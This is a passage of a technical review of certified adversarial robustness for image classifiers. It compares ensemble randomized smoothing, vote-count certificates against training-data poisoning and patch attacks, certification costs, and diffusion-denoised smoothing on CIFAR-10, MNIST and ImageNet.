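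Choosing the best result on the test images is a further source of error. For members trained with noise on CIFAR-10, the paper lists 26 combinations of noise level and loss weights for DRT and reports the best one at each radius. For the ensemble without DRT, there were only three results to choose from, one for each noise level. Having more to choose from inflates the DRT result somewhat, but hardly by the nine points that separate 24.9% with DRT from 15.9%, the best average without it, at a radius of 1.5.

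### Is the gain due to diversity?

Yang and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together on CIFAR-10 members trained with noise. At a radius of 1.5, averaging alone gives 15.9% certified accuracy. The confidence-margin loss raises this to 17.2%, the gradient-diversity loss to 20.2%, and both together to 24.9%. On MNIST at a radius of 2.5, the gradient-diversity loss alone reaches 29.0%, the same as both losses together.

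So the gradient-diversity loss matters most at large radii, but its effect does not necessarily come from diversity. Another experiment certified one member of each DRT ensemble on its own.

| Test set, radius and training | Ordinary single network | One member after DRT | Three members after DRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1.5, noise | 13.6% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5, adversarial | 21.9% | 28.6% | 30.3% |
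| MNIST, 2.5, noise | 11.5% | 28.6% | 29.0% |
| MNIST, 2.5, adversarial | 24.0% | 34.1% | 34.8% |

A single member trained with DRT achieves 80% to 98% of the total improvement. Combining the three members adds 0.4 to 1.7 points, no more than it adds for members trained without DRT. DRT therefore probably works mainly by improving each network separately, flattening its gradients and widening its margins. If diversity were the main cause, most of the improvement would come from combining the members.

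The paper doesn't test a single network trained for the same extra time with the same penalties on its own gradient and margin. It doesn't describe a second stage of training for the ordinary networks, so the longer training may also account for part of the gain.

DRT is still useful as a training method. For members trained with noise, a DRT step on a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images took 3.82 seconds, compared with 6.39 seconds for adversarial training. The resulting ensemble certifies slightly more images at a radius of 1.5 than a single adversarially trained network. Yang and colleagues also searched for the best averaging weights after DRT, but this added at most 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

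### Earlier and later diversity losses

Researchers had previously trained ensembles for diversity to help them resist attacks. An attack computed on one network often fools others, and the researchers hoped that more varied members would share fewer weaknesses.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a loss called ADP, which makes the members disagree about the wrong labels. It removes the correct label from each member's list of confidences and measures the volume spanned by the remaining lists. For two members with lists scaled to length 1, the measure is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular, as when each member puts all its remaining confidence on a different wrong label. Different runner-up labels also let averaging raise the score margin.

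*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) uses a loss called GAL, which penalizes small angles between the gradients of the members' training losses. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a similar measure of how far the gradients diverge and finds that ensembles whose gradients diverge more by this measure are harder to attack.

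Jonas and Evans pointed out in 2020 that such work had tested diverse ensembles only against existing attacks and certified none of them. Yang and colleagues later added ADP and GAL to the training of smoothed ensembles and computed certificates. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three members trained with noise, using the best setting for each radius.

| Added loss | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
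|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| ADP | 83.0% | 52.2% | 28.8% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| GAL | 82.2% | 53.6% | 27.6% | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |

Except at some radii on MNIST, ADP and GAL changed certified accuracy by at most about two points, up or down. At a radius of 1.75 on MNIST, they raised it from 49.0% to 53.2% and 54.4%, while DRT reached 60.2%. At 2.5 they added no more than one point. The paper doesn't report how many settings were tried for ADP and GAL, so the comparison may favour DRT.

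The difference fits the results for single members. GAL depends only on the angles between gradients, so it does not penalize large gradients that point in different directions. ADP puts no direct limit on gradients. If most of DRT's gain comes from flatter members, a loss that ignores gradient length would not produce that gain.

Later research still focuses on attacks. *LOTOS* and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) both survey methods that diversify the members' fragile features or combine existing diversity methods with adversarial training. They also mention a margin-based method from 2022 that did not improve on earlier ones.

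The 2026 system CEAR, by Sadig and colleagues, comes with certificates. It draws each member's training noise level at random from 0.5 to 1.5 times a base value. The paper also reports results with the same noise level for all members, which isolates the effect of varying it. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for CEAR's two ways of combining members.

| Base noise level and rule | Radius | Same noise | Varied noise |
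|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, weighted average | 1.0 | 15% | 20% |
| 1.0, weighted average | 1.5 | 8% | 15% |
| 1.0, geometric median | 1.5 | 11% | 12% |
| 0.5, weighted average | 1.0 | 22% | 23% |
| 0.5, geometric median | 1.0 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.5, geometric median | 1.5 | 11% | 8% |

Varied noise helps the weighted average, especially at the higher noise level, but worsens the geometric median at the lower level. Sadig and colleagues do not measure the angles between the members' gradients, so the gains may have another cause, such as a few members that happened to train with more noise.

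The paper also reports that attacks on CEAR succeed less often. With changes of up to 0.03 per coordinate on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 46% for the weighted average with varied noise, 60% for the paper's version of SWEEN and 97% for a single smoothed network. However, each attack on an ensemble targeted one member at a time, while the attack on the single network targeted the whole classifier. An attacker who knew all five members could target their combined output and would probably succeed more often. The paper does not compare CEAR with DRT.

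## When is the vote margin enough by itself?

A small change to an input reaches every member of an ordinary ensemble, so we needed more than the votes to certify the result, such as the members' own certificates or a count over noisy copies of the input. The votes alone are enough if the ensemble is designed so that a limited change can reach only a few members.

If a change can affect at most m members, the worst case is that all m voted for the winning label A and switch to the runner-up. Each switch takes one vote from A and gives one to the runner-up, so the vote margin falls by at most 2m. A margin of more than 2m therefore certifies that the prediction stays A.

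Like the counting rule for members' certificates, this argument doesn't assume independent errors. The members also don't need to be robust, because the limit m follows from which data each member sees.

### Separate training data

In a *data poisoning* attack, someone tampers with the examples from which a network learns in order to change its later answers. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced an ensemble (DPA) that certifies its answers against such tampering:

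1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each training example to one of k sets. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k.
2. One network trains on each set.
3. The k networks take a hard vote. In a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed order wins.

Inserting or deleting a training example changes one set, so it affects only one member. This holds only because each example's set depends on that example alone. If the system assigned examples to sets in turn, an extra one at the start would shift all the others and affect every member. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged set always produces the same member. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each set and fix the random seeds.

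For each rival label, the number of changes that A can survive is

(votes for A − votes for the rival − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie against A and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the smallest of these numbers. If A leads by 30 votes to 15, the certificate is 7 whichever label wins ties, because seven switches leave 23 to 22 and an eighth makes it 22 to 23. The tie rule matters at 30 to 14, where eight switches produce a tie. The certificate is then 8 if A wins ties and 7 if it doesn't.

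This radius counts insertions and deletions of training examples, not distance in the input. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. If the altered version belongs to a different member's training set, one member loses an example and another gains one. A certificate of 7 therefore covers seven insertions but only three arbitrary alterations.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a vote among models trained on separate training sets also protects against hidden triggers planted during training, provided the triggers have no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

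### The price of training on less data

Even a unanimous vote of k members certifies at most k/2 changes, so a large certificate needs many members. But each member learns from only 1/k of the data, so adding members makes each one less accurate. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

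| Training set | Members | Examples per member | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
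| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Voting recovers much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 members raises the largest possible certificate from 25 changes to 125, but the median certificate falls from 9 to 5 because the members agree less. The larger ensemble is still better against larger attacks. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) repeated the experiment in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. At 20 changes, certified accuracy was 34.0% with 250 members and 19.4% with 50. At 10 changes, the smaller ensemble was slightly ahead, with 46.4% against 44.3%.

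Splitting the training data reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every member can learn from all of them without their labels, and only the labels need splitting. In this variant, a flipped label counts as one change. With 50 members on CIFAR-10, the vote is 90.9% accurate, compared with 70.2% when the images are split too, though the training method also differs. The median certificate is 25 flipped labels, the maximum possible with 50 members. With 1,000 members, accuracy falls only to 89.0% and the median rises to 392.

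### What overlap costs and gains

*Bagging*, a much older method, trains each member on a random sample of the data, so one example can reach several members. The samples are usually large, and one standard recommendation is to include half of the data in each. A single poisoned example then reaches about half of the members. The vote count cannot certify robustness to even one poisoned example, because that would require a margin of more than twice the number of affected members, which is impossible.

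Small samples avoid this problem. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider samples of s examples, drawn with replacement from n. If an attacker alters r of the n examples, a sample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. A therefore remains the winner as long as

p_A − p_B > 2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)^s),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that a member trained on a random sample returns A and the runner-up. This is the half-margin rule with shares of members in place of votes. For n = 60,000, s = 100 and a lead of 0.8, it certifies 305 altered examples. Insertions and deletions also change n, which makes the formula slightly longer. Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger number from these two probabilities without assumptions about the training method.

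An ensemble of 1,000 networks, each trained on a random sample of 100 examples, reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 poisoned examples. But its certificate relies on estimates of p_A and p_B, the probabilities of the two leading classes, from a limited number of trained networks, so it holds only with high probability. Wang and colleagues object that the risk of a wrong certificate, which DPA does not have, accumulates as a deployed system answers more queries.

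Letting the members' training sets overlap at random also gains little over keeping them separate. In an example from Levine and Feizi, an attacker flips 200 of 60,000 labels and each member trains on 50. Flipped labels reach 15.4% of the members with random samples and at most 16.7% with separate sets.

Wang and colleagues report that DPA certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 images at 10 changes and about 34% at 20, while random sampling certifies less than 40% and 25%. The comparison is fair for insertions but not for alterations, because an altered example counts as one change in Jia and colleagues' analysis and two in DPA's. Against ten altered examples, DPA therefore certifies about 34% of images and random sampling less than 40%, so either method could be ahead.

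*Finite aggregation*, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, trains members on data that overlaps by design. It splits the data into k·d small sets and gives each set to d of the k·d members. Each member still trains on 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the members. The gain comes from checking how the d members that share a set actually vote. Switching a member's vote to the rival closes the gap by 2 if the member voted for A, by 1 if it voted for a third label, and by 0 if it already voted for the rival. The certificate adds up these amounts for the most damaging sets.

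Suppose ten members share small sets in pairs (d = 2). Five vote for A, the other five each vote for a different label, and every pair contains one member of each kind. A leads every rival by 4 votes. A pair can close that gap by at most 3, so A survives one change whatever the tie rule. If we assumed instead that one change could switch two supporters of A to the same rival, the lead could shrink to zero.

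Finite aggregation improved on DPA's certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, while standard accuracy stayed almost the same. The largest gains required 32 times as many networks, which meant 1,600 instead of 50 on CIFAR-10.

All these certificates let the attacker choose a new poisoned training set for each test input. A real attacker has to use one set against all inputs, so fewer answers can change. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes the largest number of answers that one poisoned set can change. It also replaces bagging's random draws with a hash rule that limits how many members train on each example. For a single change to the training set and 50 members on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues certified 67.85% of the images individually, but found that accuracy over the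 whole test set can't fall below 68.79%.

### A run-off between the top two labels

The half-margin rule doesn't use the votes of members that choose neither A nor its strongest rival. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two labels with the most votes, in which every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose that four of nine members vote for A, two for B and one each for C, D and E. Ties go to A, and the other five members all rank A second. In the ordinary vote, A leads B by 4 to 2, so its win is certified against a change in any one member's vote. In a run-off, A beats B by 7 to 2.

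A certificate for the run-off must cover more kinds of attack. The attacker can make B beat A in the second round, lift two rivals above A so that A misses that round, or replace B with a label that does better against A. Rezaei and colleagues compute a lower bound on the changes each attack needs and certify any number below the smallest bound. In the example, every attack needs at least three changes, so the run-off certifies two.

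The run-off requires no additional training. It raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB, though standard accuracy fell slightly. For larger attacks on CIFAR-10, it did better than finite aggregation with 32 times as many networks. Training 250 members took about 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 47.3 hours for finite aggregation with d = 16.

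Members can also be small ensembles. In a boosted version, each member averages d networks trained on the same set, so each training example still affects only one member. This version has the paper's largest gain, reaching 47.6% at 20 changes on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.9% for finite aggregation.

That figure looks doubtful. It comes from 32 networks per member, and with 16 the result is only 27.5%. In the paper's other comparisons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, doubling the number of networks per member changed certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

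There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is at most proportional to the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed for a correct answer. If a task needs 1,000 examples, a training set of 50,000 can supply 50 members with separate data, and their vote tolerates up to 25 changes. If the conjecture is true and the members learn from as few examples as possible, DPA and finite aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

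### When one flipped label is not enough to turn a member

The vote count assumes that one change to the training data can flip a member's vote, which is often too pessimistic for a member trained on thousands of examples. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with the number of label flips each member can withstand.

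Suppose there are two classes and five members, four of which vote for A. Changing these four votes would take 3, 8, 20 and 40 flipped labels, respectively. An attacker must change two of them to change the ensemble's prediction, which requires at least 3 + 8 = 11 flips, so the ensemble's certificate is 10 flips. The vote count alone certifies only 1 flip.

The numbers of label flips needed to change each member's vote add up because flipping a label in one member's training set doesn't affect the other members. In contrast, one perturbation of a shared input can change several members' votes at once.

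With more than two labels, an attacker may need less change to turn some members to a third label, even though each switch then closes the gap by 1 instead of 2. Finding the combination that needs the least change is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items that reach a target value with the least total weight. Here the computing time grows only with the square of the number of members.

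The method also needs the minimum number of training labels that must be flipped to change each member's prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly study infinitely wide networks, which have an exact formula. With two labels, a member's score is a sum with one term per training example, and flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its term. If the terms are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 15. Flipping the largest term leaves 5, and flipping the two largest makes the score negative, at −3, so changing this member's prediction takes two flips. With more than two labels, the method computes close upper and lower bounds on the number of flips.

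The table compares the new certificates with the highest value the vote count could certify for the same number of members. The median covers only correctly classified images.

| Training set | Members | Ceiling of the vote count | New median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 6 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 600 | 82 |

For small ensembles, the bound is more than 40 times larger than any bound provable from the votes alone. This advantage disappears in large ensembles, because a member trained on few labels often changes its prediction after a single label flip.

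The paper's main result on CIFAR-10 is a median of 219 certified flips, 26.5% more than the 173 it is compared with, using a hundredth of the members. Both ensembles use the same type of member. With other types, Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 from the vote count alone, and 485 on MNIST with 1,200 members. The new method greatly improves what we can prove about small ensembles, but its medians are not the largest published.

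The advantage of small ensembles also depends on strong regularisation, a training penalty that limits the influence of a few labels. With weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, the median certificate rose almost in proportion to the number of members. When the members were individually robust, splitting the data could lower certified accuracy, and in several experiments a single network trained on all the data did better than the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, one network kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flipped labels, twice the maximum for a vote of 1,000 members.

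These certificates cover only flipped labels and are exact only in the limit of infinite width. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a looser method from 2025 that bounds how far poisoned labels can shift a network's parameters. In a small test on CIFAR-10, the looser method still gave substantially higher certified accuracy than the vote count. Another certificate from 2025 is exact for single wide networks but can handle only a few hundred training examples.

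### A patch on the image

The same argument applies when each vote comes from a separate part of the input. In a *patch attack*, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region arbitrarily, for instance by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. Levine and Feizi had earlier designed a defence in which each vote comes from a view of a single strip or block of the image. If a patch of a given size can touch at most D views, a lead of more than 2D votes guarantees that no such patch can change the prediction.

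Suppose an image is 32 by 32 pixels and a patch is 5 by 5. Each view is a vertical strip four pixels wide, with one strip starting at each of the 32 columns and wrapping around at the edge. The patch touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, wherever it lies. If A wins by 25 votes to 7, its lead of 18 is more than 2 × 8 = 16, so no such patch can change the answer. Even if all eight votes switch, A still wins by 17 to 15.

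Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels need a smaller lead. The patch touches at most 8 × 8 = 64 of the 1,024 possible blocks, so a lead of more than 128 votes is enough. That is 12.5% of the total, compared with 50% for the strips. But each vote is likely to be less accurate, because a block contains only 16 pixels and a strip contains 128. The same trade-off applies to training data, where giving each member less makes it less likely to be affected by an attack but also less reliable.

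The voters can be a single network applied to different views, and usually are. The certificate is still valid because the network gives the same answer as before on any view that the patch doesn't touch.

### Why small changes to the whole input defeat the count

An L2 or L-infinity perturbation can change every pixel slightly. Every strip and block then contains altered pixels, so D equals the number of voters. The certificate would require a lead of more than twice the number of votes, which is impossible. In general, the vote margin can certify a prediction only if the perturbation reaches fewer than half of the voters.

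The count records only whether a change reaches a voter, not how large the change is. Changing the brightness of every pixel by one level therefore removes the guarantee as completely as replacing the whole image. The same happens to DPA if an attacker can alter every training image a little. A certificate that takes advantage of small changes depends on how much change each member can withstand, which the votes don't show.

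## Is an ensemble worth its cost against one better network?

When an attacker can change the whole input slightly, the clearest gains so far come from smoothing an ensemble, which multiplies the computation by the number of members. Every member must classify every noisy copy of the input, so with ten members and the usual 100,100 copies, one certificate takes 1,001,000 network evaluations. In the experiments of Horváth and colleagues, certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor took 4.1 hours with a single network and 41.2 hours with ten, or about five minutes per image for the ensemble. Training time grows in the same way, so if one ImageNet network takes 85 hours on four processors, as it did in their experiments, three take 255 hours.

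A fair comparison gives the single network the same budget, which could pay for more noisy copies, a larger network or better training.

### More copies or more members?

Adding members to the ensemble can raise p_A itself, whereas sampling more noisy copies of the input only makes the estimate of p_A more precise. The extra copies matter most when p_A is close to 1, because they increase the largest radius that can be certified. Using a million copies raises that maximum from 3.81 to 4.35 times sigma.

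Horváth and colleagues compared the two uses of the same number of evaluations, using ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 (sigma 0.5) and three on ImageNet (sigma 1.0). The table gives the average certified radius (ACR).

| Test set and training | One network, 100,000 copies | One network, as many evaluations as the ensemble | Ensemble, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
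| CIFAR-10, consistency | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet, consistency | 1.022 | 1.060 | 1.108 |

The near tie in the second row comes from the limit on the radius the ensemble can certify. With 100,000 copies at this noise level, that limit is 1.9, so at a radius of 2.0 the ensemble certifies none of the images, while the single network, with its extra copies, certifies 14.6%. At every radius up to 1.75, the ensemble is ahead by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, and the extra copies raised the single network's certified accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Certifying a radius of 2.0 at sigma = 0.5 takes more than 100,000 copies with either classifier.

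### Cheaper certificates that remain sound

Often we only need to know whether the certified radius reaches a preset value. Horváth and colleagues test this in stages, using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and then 120,000 noisy copies. After each stage, the procedure stops if it has certified the preset radius or if it is very unlikely to do so. Otherwise it draws a larger, fresh set.

The procedure checks up to four times, and each check could produce a false certificate by chance. It therefore divides the permitted error of 0.1% by four, which keeps the total chance of a false certificate below 0.1%. The last check uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for the stricter limit. Giving up early can lose a valid certificate but can't create a false one.

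For a radius of 0.25 at sigma = 0.25, p_A must be at least 0.841, and 96 correct answers on the first 100 copies are enough to prove this. A radius of 0.75 requires a p_A of at least 0.9987, which can't be proved even with 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000. The savings are therefore largest at small radii, where the ensemble needed up to 55 times fewer copies. The procedure only checks whether a single radius can be certified, so it doesn't produce an average certified radius (ACR).

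A second way to save computation is to run fewer members on each noisy copy. The system ranks the members by their accuracy on separate noisy images and runs the best K first. If they agree on a label, it returns that label without running the others. This rule still assigns exactly one label to each noisy copy, so the smoothing theorem covers it. For ten networks with consistency training at sigma = 0.25, K = 5 cut the time by a factor of 1.6 without lowering the ACR of 0.583. K = 2 cut the time by a factor of 3.25 and lowered the ACR to 0.576, still above the 0.546 of one network.

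With both savings, certifying the ensemble can take less time than certifying a single network in the ordinary way, but a single network can use staged sampling too. The table gives the time for 500 CIFAR-10 images at sigma = 0.25, calculated from the published times and speed-ups.

| Radius | One network, ordinary | One network, staged | Ten networks, ordinary | Ten networks, both savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
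| 0.25 | 247 minutes | 7 minutes | 2,472 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 0.75 | 247 minutes | 46 minutes | 2,472 minutes | 246 minutes |

The ensemble still costs about five times as much as one network, instead of ten times.

SWEEN, the weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues, has its own form of early stopping. It runs the members in order of weight and stops if the first member's confidence exceeds a threshold, or if the running average for one label exceeds one half by a margin that grows with the members' disagreement. The table shows the effect on an ensemble of six CIFAR-10 networks, which needs 600,600 evaluations per image without early stopping.

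| Noise level | Evaluations with early stopping | ACR, best member | ACR, all six members | ACR, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 246,981 | 0.491 | 0.560 | 0.547 |
| 0.50 | 349,805 | 0.574 | 0.680 | 0.672 |
| 1.00 | 431,148 | 0.563 | 0.626 | 0.624 |

Early stopping keeps 81% to 97% of the gain over the best member. The stopping margin comes from a statistical formula that treats the members as a random sample, which they are not. The certificate doesn't depend on that formula, because a bad stop can only change the count. But the certificate covers only the ensemble with early stopping, so the deployed system must use the same stopping rule.

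The evaluation counts are only a rough guide to computing time. The largest of the six networks takes about six times as much computation per image as the smallest, and the paper doesn't report which networks the rule usually skips.

### Several small networks or one large one?

An ensemble doesn't have to need more compute than a single network if its members are smaller. Horváth and colleagues used networks with 20 and with 110 layers. Certifying 500 images takes 4.1 hours with either five small networks or one large one. Training the five small networks takes about 15% longer than training the large one. The table gives their ACR on CIFAR-10.

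| Training and noise level | One small network | One large network | Five small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.25 | 0.434 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Noise, 0.50 | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.615 |
| Noise, 1.00 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.590 |
| Consistency, 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.546 | 0.547 |
| Consistency, 0.50 | 0.691 | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| Consistency, 1.00 | 0.757 | 0.778 | 0.779 |

With the same amount of computation, the ensemble is clearly better than the large network under noise training and about equal or slightly better under consistency training. The large network is a weak baseline in the first three rows, where its 90 extra layers barely improved on the small network. A wider network or a more modern design might have performed better with the same computation.

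Liu and colleagues report a similar result for members trained with the method of Zhai and colleagues, which directly maximizes the certified radius. At a noise level of 0.5, an ensemble of three small networks took 33.9 hours to train and reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.727, while a single 110-layer network took 49.4 hours and reached 0.726. The ensemble also has 36% fewer parameters.

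Better training can raise the average certified radius (ACR) more than adding members does. At a noise level of 0.5, consistency training raises the ACR of one large network from 0.535 to 0.708. Training takes 3.3 hours instead of 1.7, and certification takes no longer. An ensemble of ten networks trained with noise reaches only 0.648 after 17.4 hours of training, and certifying it takes ten times as long.

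A single network trained with a later method can also match the ensembles of 2021. At the same noise level, a 110-layer network trained with CAT-RS (2023) has an ACR of 0.757, compared with 0.756 for an ensemble of ten networks with consistency training. Their certified accuracies differ by less than three percentage points at every listed radius, although the two results may not use the same test images. At a noise level of 0.25, the ensemble still has the higher ACR, 0.583 against 0.562.

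The literature seems to lack a comparison between an ensemble and a single network that has the same total number of parameters, a modern design and the best available training. It also seems to lack a comparison between one CAT-RS network and an ensemble of several, which would show whether ensembling still helps once training has improved this much. The gains from ensembling shrink as the members' training gets better, so we can't assume that ensembling would add another 5% to 20%.

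### Do the gains depend on the measure?

Most of these comparisons use average certified radius (ACR). In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it. Two of the paper's four authors, Müller and Vechev, also worked on the ensemble study by Horváth and colleagues.

The main objection to the average certified radius (ACR) is that the radius grows very steeply as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Increases that leave p_A below one half add nothing.

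The extreme case is a classifier that always returns the same label. On a test set with two equally common labels, it is right half of the time, with a p_A of 1. At sigma = 1 and with 100,000 noisy copies per input, its average certified radius (ACR) is 1.9, while a classifier that returns the correct label on 90% of the noisy copies of every input can't exceed 1.28. With only 100 copies, the constant classifier's ACR is 0.750 and the other's is 0.756, so the ranking can depend on how many copies the certifier draws.

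Sun and colleagues found the same bias in real training methods. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 1.0, replacing noise training with CAT-RS raises the ACR from 0.534 to 0.815 but lowers accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 43.2%. They then designed a method to exploit the bias. It discards hard images during training, shows the network easy ones more often and searches for noise that causes errors on them. It reached an ACR of 0.844, higher than any other method they tested, with an accuracy of 42.0%.

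Ensembling could raise the ACR in the same way, since voting makes predictions more reliable on inputs that members usually get right and less reliable on those they usually get wrong. Sun and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a classifier is better only if, at every threshold from one half to 1, it has more inputs with p_A above that threshold. For a fixed noise level and number of copies, passing this test means higher certified accuracy at every radius.

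In six of the nine comparisons by Horváth and colleagues, an ensemble of ten large networks has higher certified accuracy than the single network at every listed radius that can be certified. In the other three, the ensemble's certified accuracy is lower at some radii, by at most 0.8 percentage points, or four images out of 500. These three are also the only comparisons where the ensemble raises the average certified radius (ACR) by less than 5%, so the larger gains don't come from easy inputs at the expense of hard ones.

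When two classifiers differ in kind, the one with the higher ACR can have lower certified accuracy at some radii. A single network with consistency training has a higher ACR than an ensemble of ten networks with noise training (0.708 against 0.648). But the ensemble has higher certified accuracy at radii up to 0.5, with 69.0% against 63.2% at radius zero, and the single network is ahead from 0.75 onwards. In SWEEN's comparison at a noise level of 1.0, an ensemble of three small networks has a slightly higher ACR than one large network (0.796 against 0.792), but the large network has higher certified accuracy at every listed radius up to 1.5 and is 5.5 percentage points ahead at radius zero.

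Sun and colleagues also suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. This suits a user who knows which radius matters, but it can hide how much standard accuracy is lost to certify a large radius. In their survey of 13 papers, they credit the Diversity Regularized Training of Yang and colleagues with an improvement at every radius. However, the setting that does best at large radii lowered standard accuracy by 18 points for members trained with noise.

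### What the leading systems do instead

Much of the recent progress has come from putting a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022. The system adds Gaussian noise as usual and gives the diffusion model the noise level, and the diffusion model removes the noise in a single step. The classifier then labels the cleaned image. The smoothing theorem applies to the pair as it does to any other classifier.

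Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested such a system in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using existing networks with no further training. They also built a version that chooses a noise level for each input. The table compares the certified accuracy of both with that of Horváth and colleagues' networks. The first three rows use the best noise level for each radius.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.25 | CIFAR-10, 2.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
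|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, consistency training | 57.2% | 29.8% | 17.4% | 54.2% | 42.2% | 25.4% |
| Ensemble (ten on CIFAR-10, three on ImageNet) | 60.4% | 32.0% | 17.6% | 57.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% |
| Diffusion denoising, no further training | 57.0% | 19.5% | 4.9% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

On ImageNet, diffusion denoising beats the ensemble by more than seven points at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, but not at 2.0. The diffusion system is also much larger, with 857 million parameters in its two networks compared with about 77 million in the ensemble's three members. On CIFAR-10, even one small network trained to handle noise does much better than diffusion denoising at the larger radii. The comparison is rough because the ensembles used 100,000 noisy copies and the diffusion systems used 10,000. Retraining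 the classifier on denoised images can improve the diffusion system significantly.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why large noise levels are a problem for denoised smoothing. The cleaned image equals the original plus the noise level, sigma, times the error in the estimated noise. Doubling sigma therefore doubles how far a given estimation error moves the image, and the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. To address this, they search for noise that makes the cleaned image as misleading as possible and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a single classifier.

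In randomized smoothing, a low noise level gives high accuracy but only small certified radii, while a high one gives larger radii but lower accuracy. Dual Randomized Smoothing trains a second network, the router, to predict the best noise level for each input. The router is itself smoothed, so it has its own certified radius, within which its prediction can't change. Inside that radius the system behaves like a classifier with one fixed noise level, so the ordinary certificate applies. The final radius is the smaller of the router's radius and the classifier's. If the router's prediction is certified up to 0.6 and the label up to 0.9, the system is certified up to 0.6.

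The benefit is that one system covers a wide range of radii. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, it scores 45.3%, against 39.2% for *Multiscale*, an earlier method that also varies the noise level. A user who needs only one radius may still do better with a fixed noise level, as the table shows.

The router can also choose between networks trained for different noise levels. It does soundly what a cascade attempts, because its choice of network has its own certificate. It also takes less compute than running every network, increasing certification time by about 60%, from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per image. But only the chosen network makes the prediction, so the others can't correct its mistakes or improve on its result.

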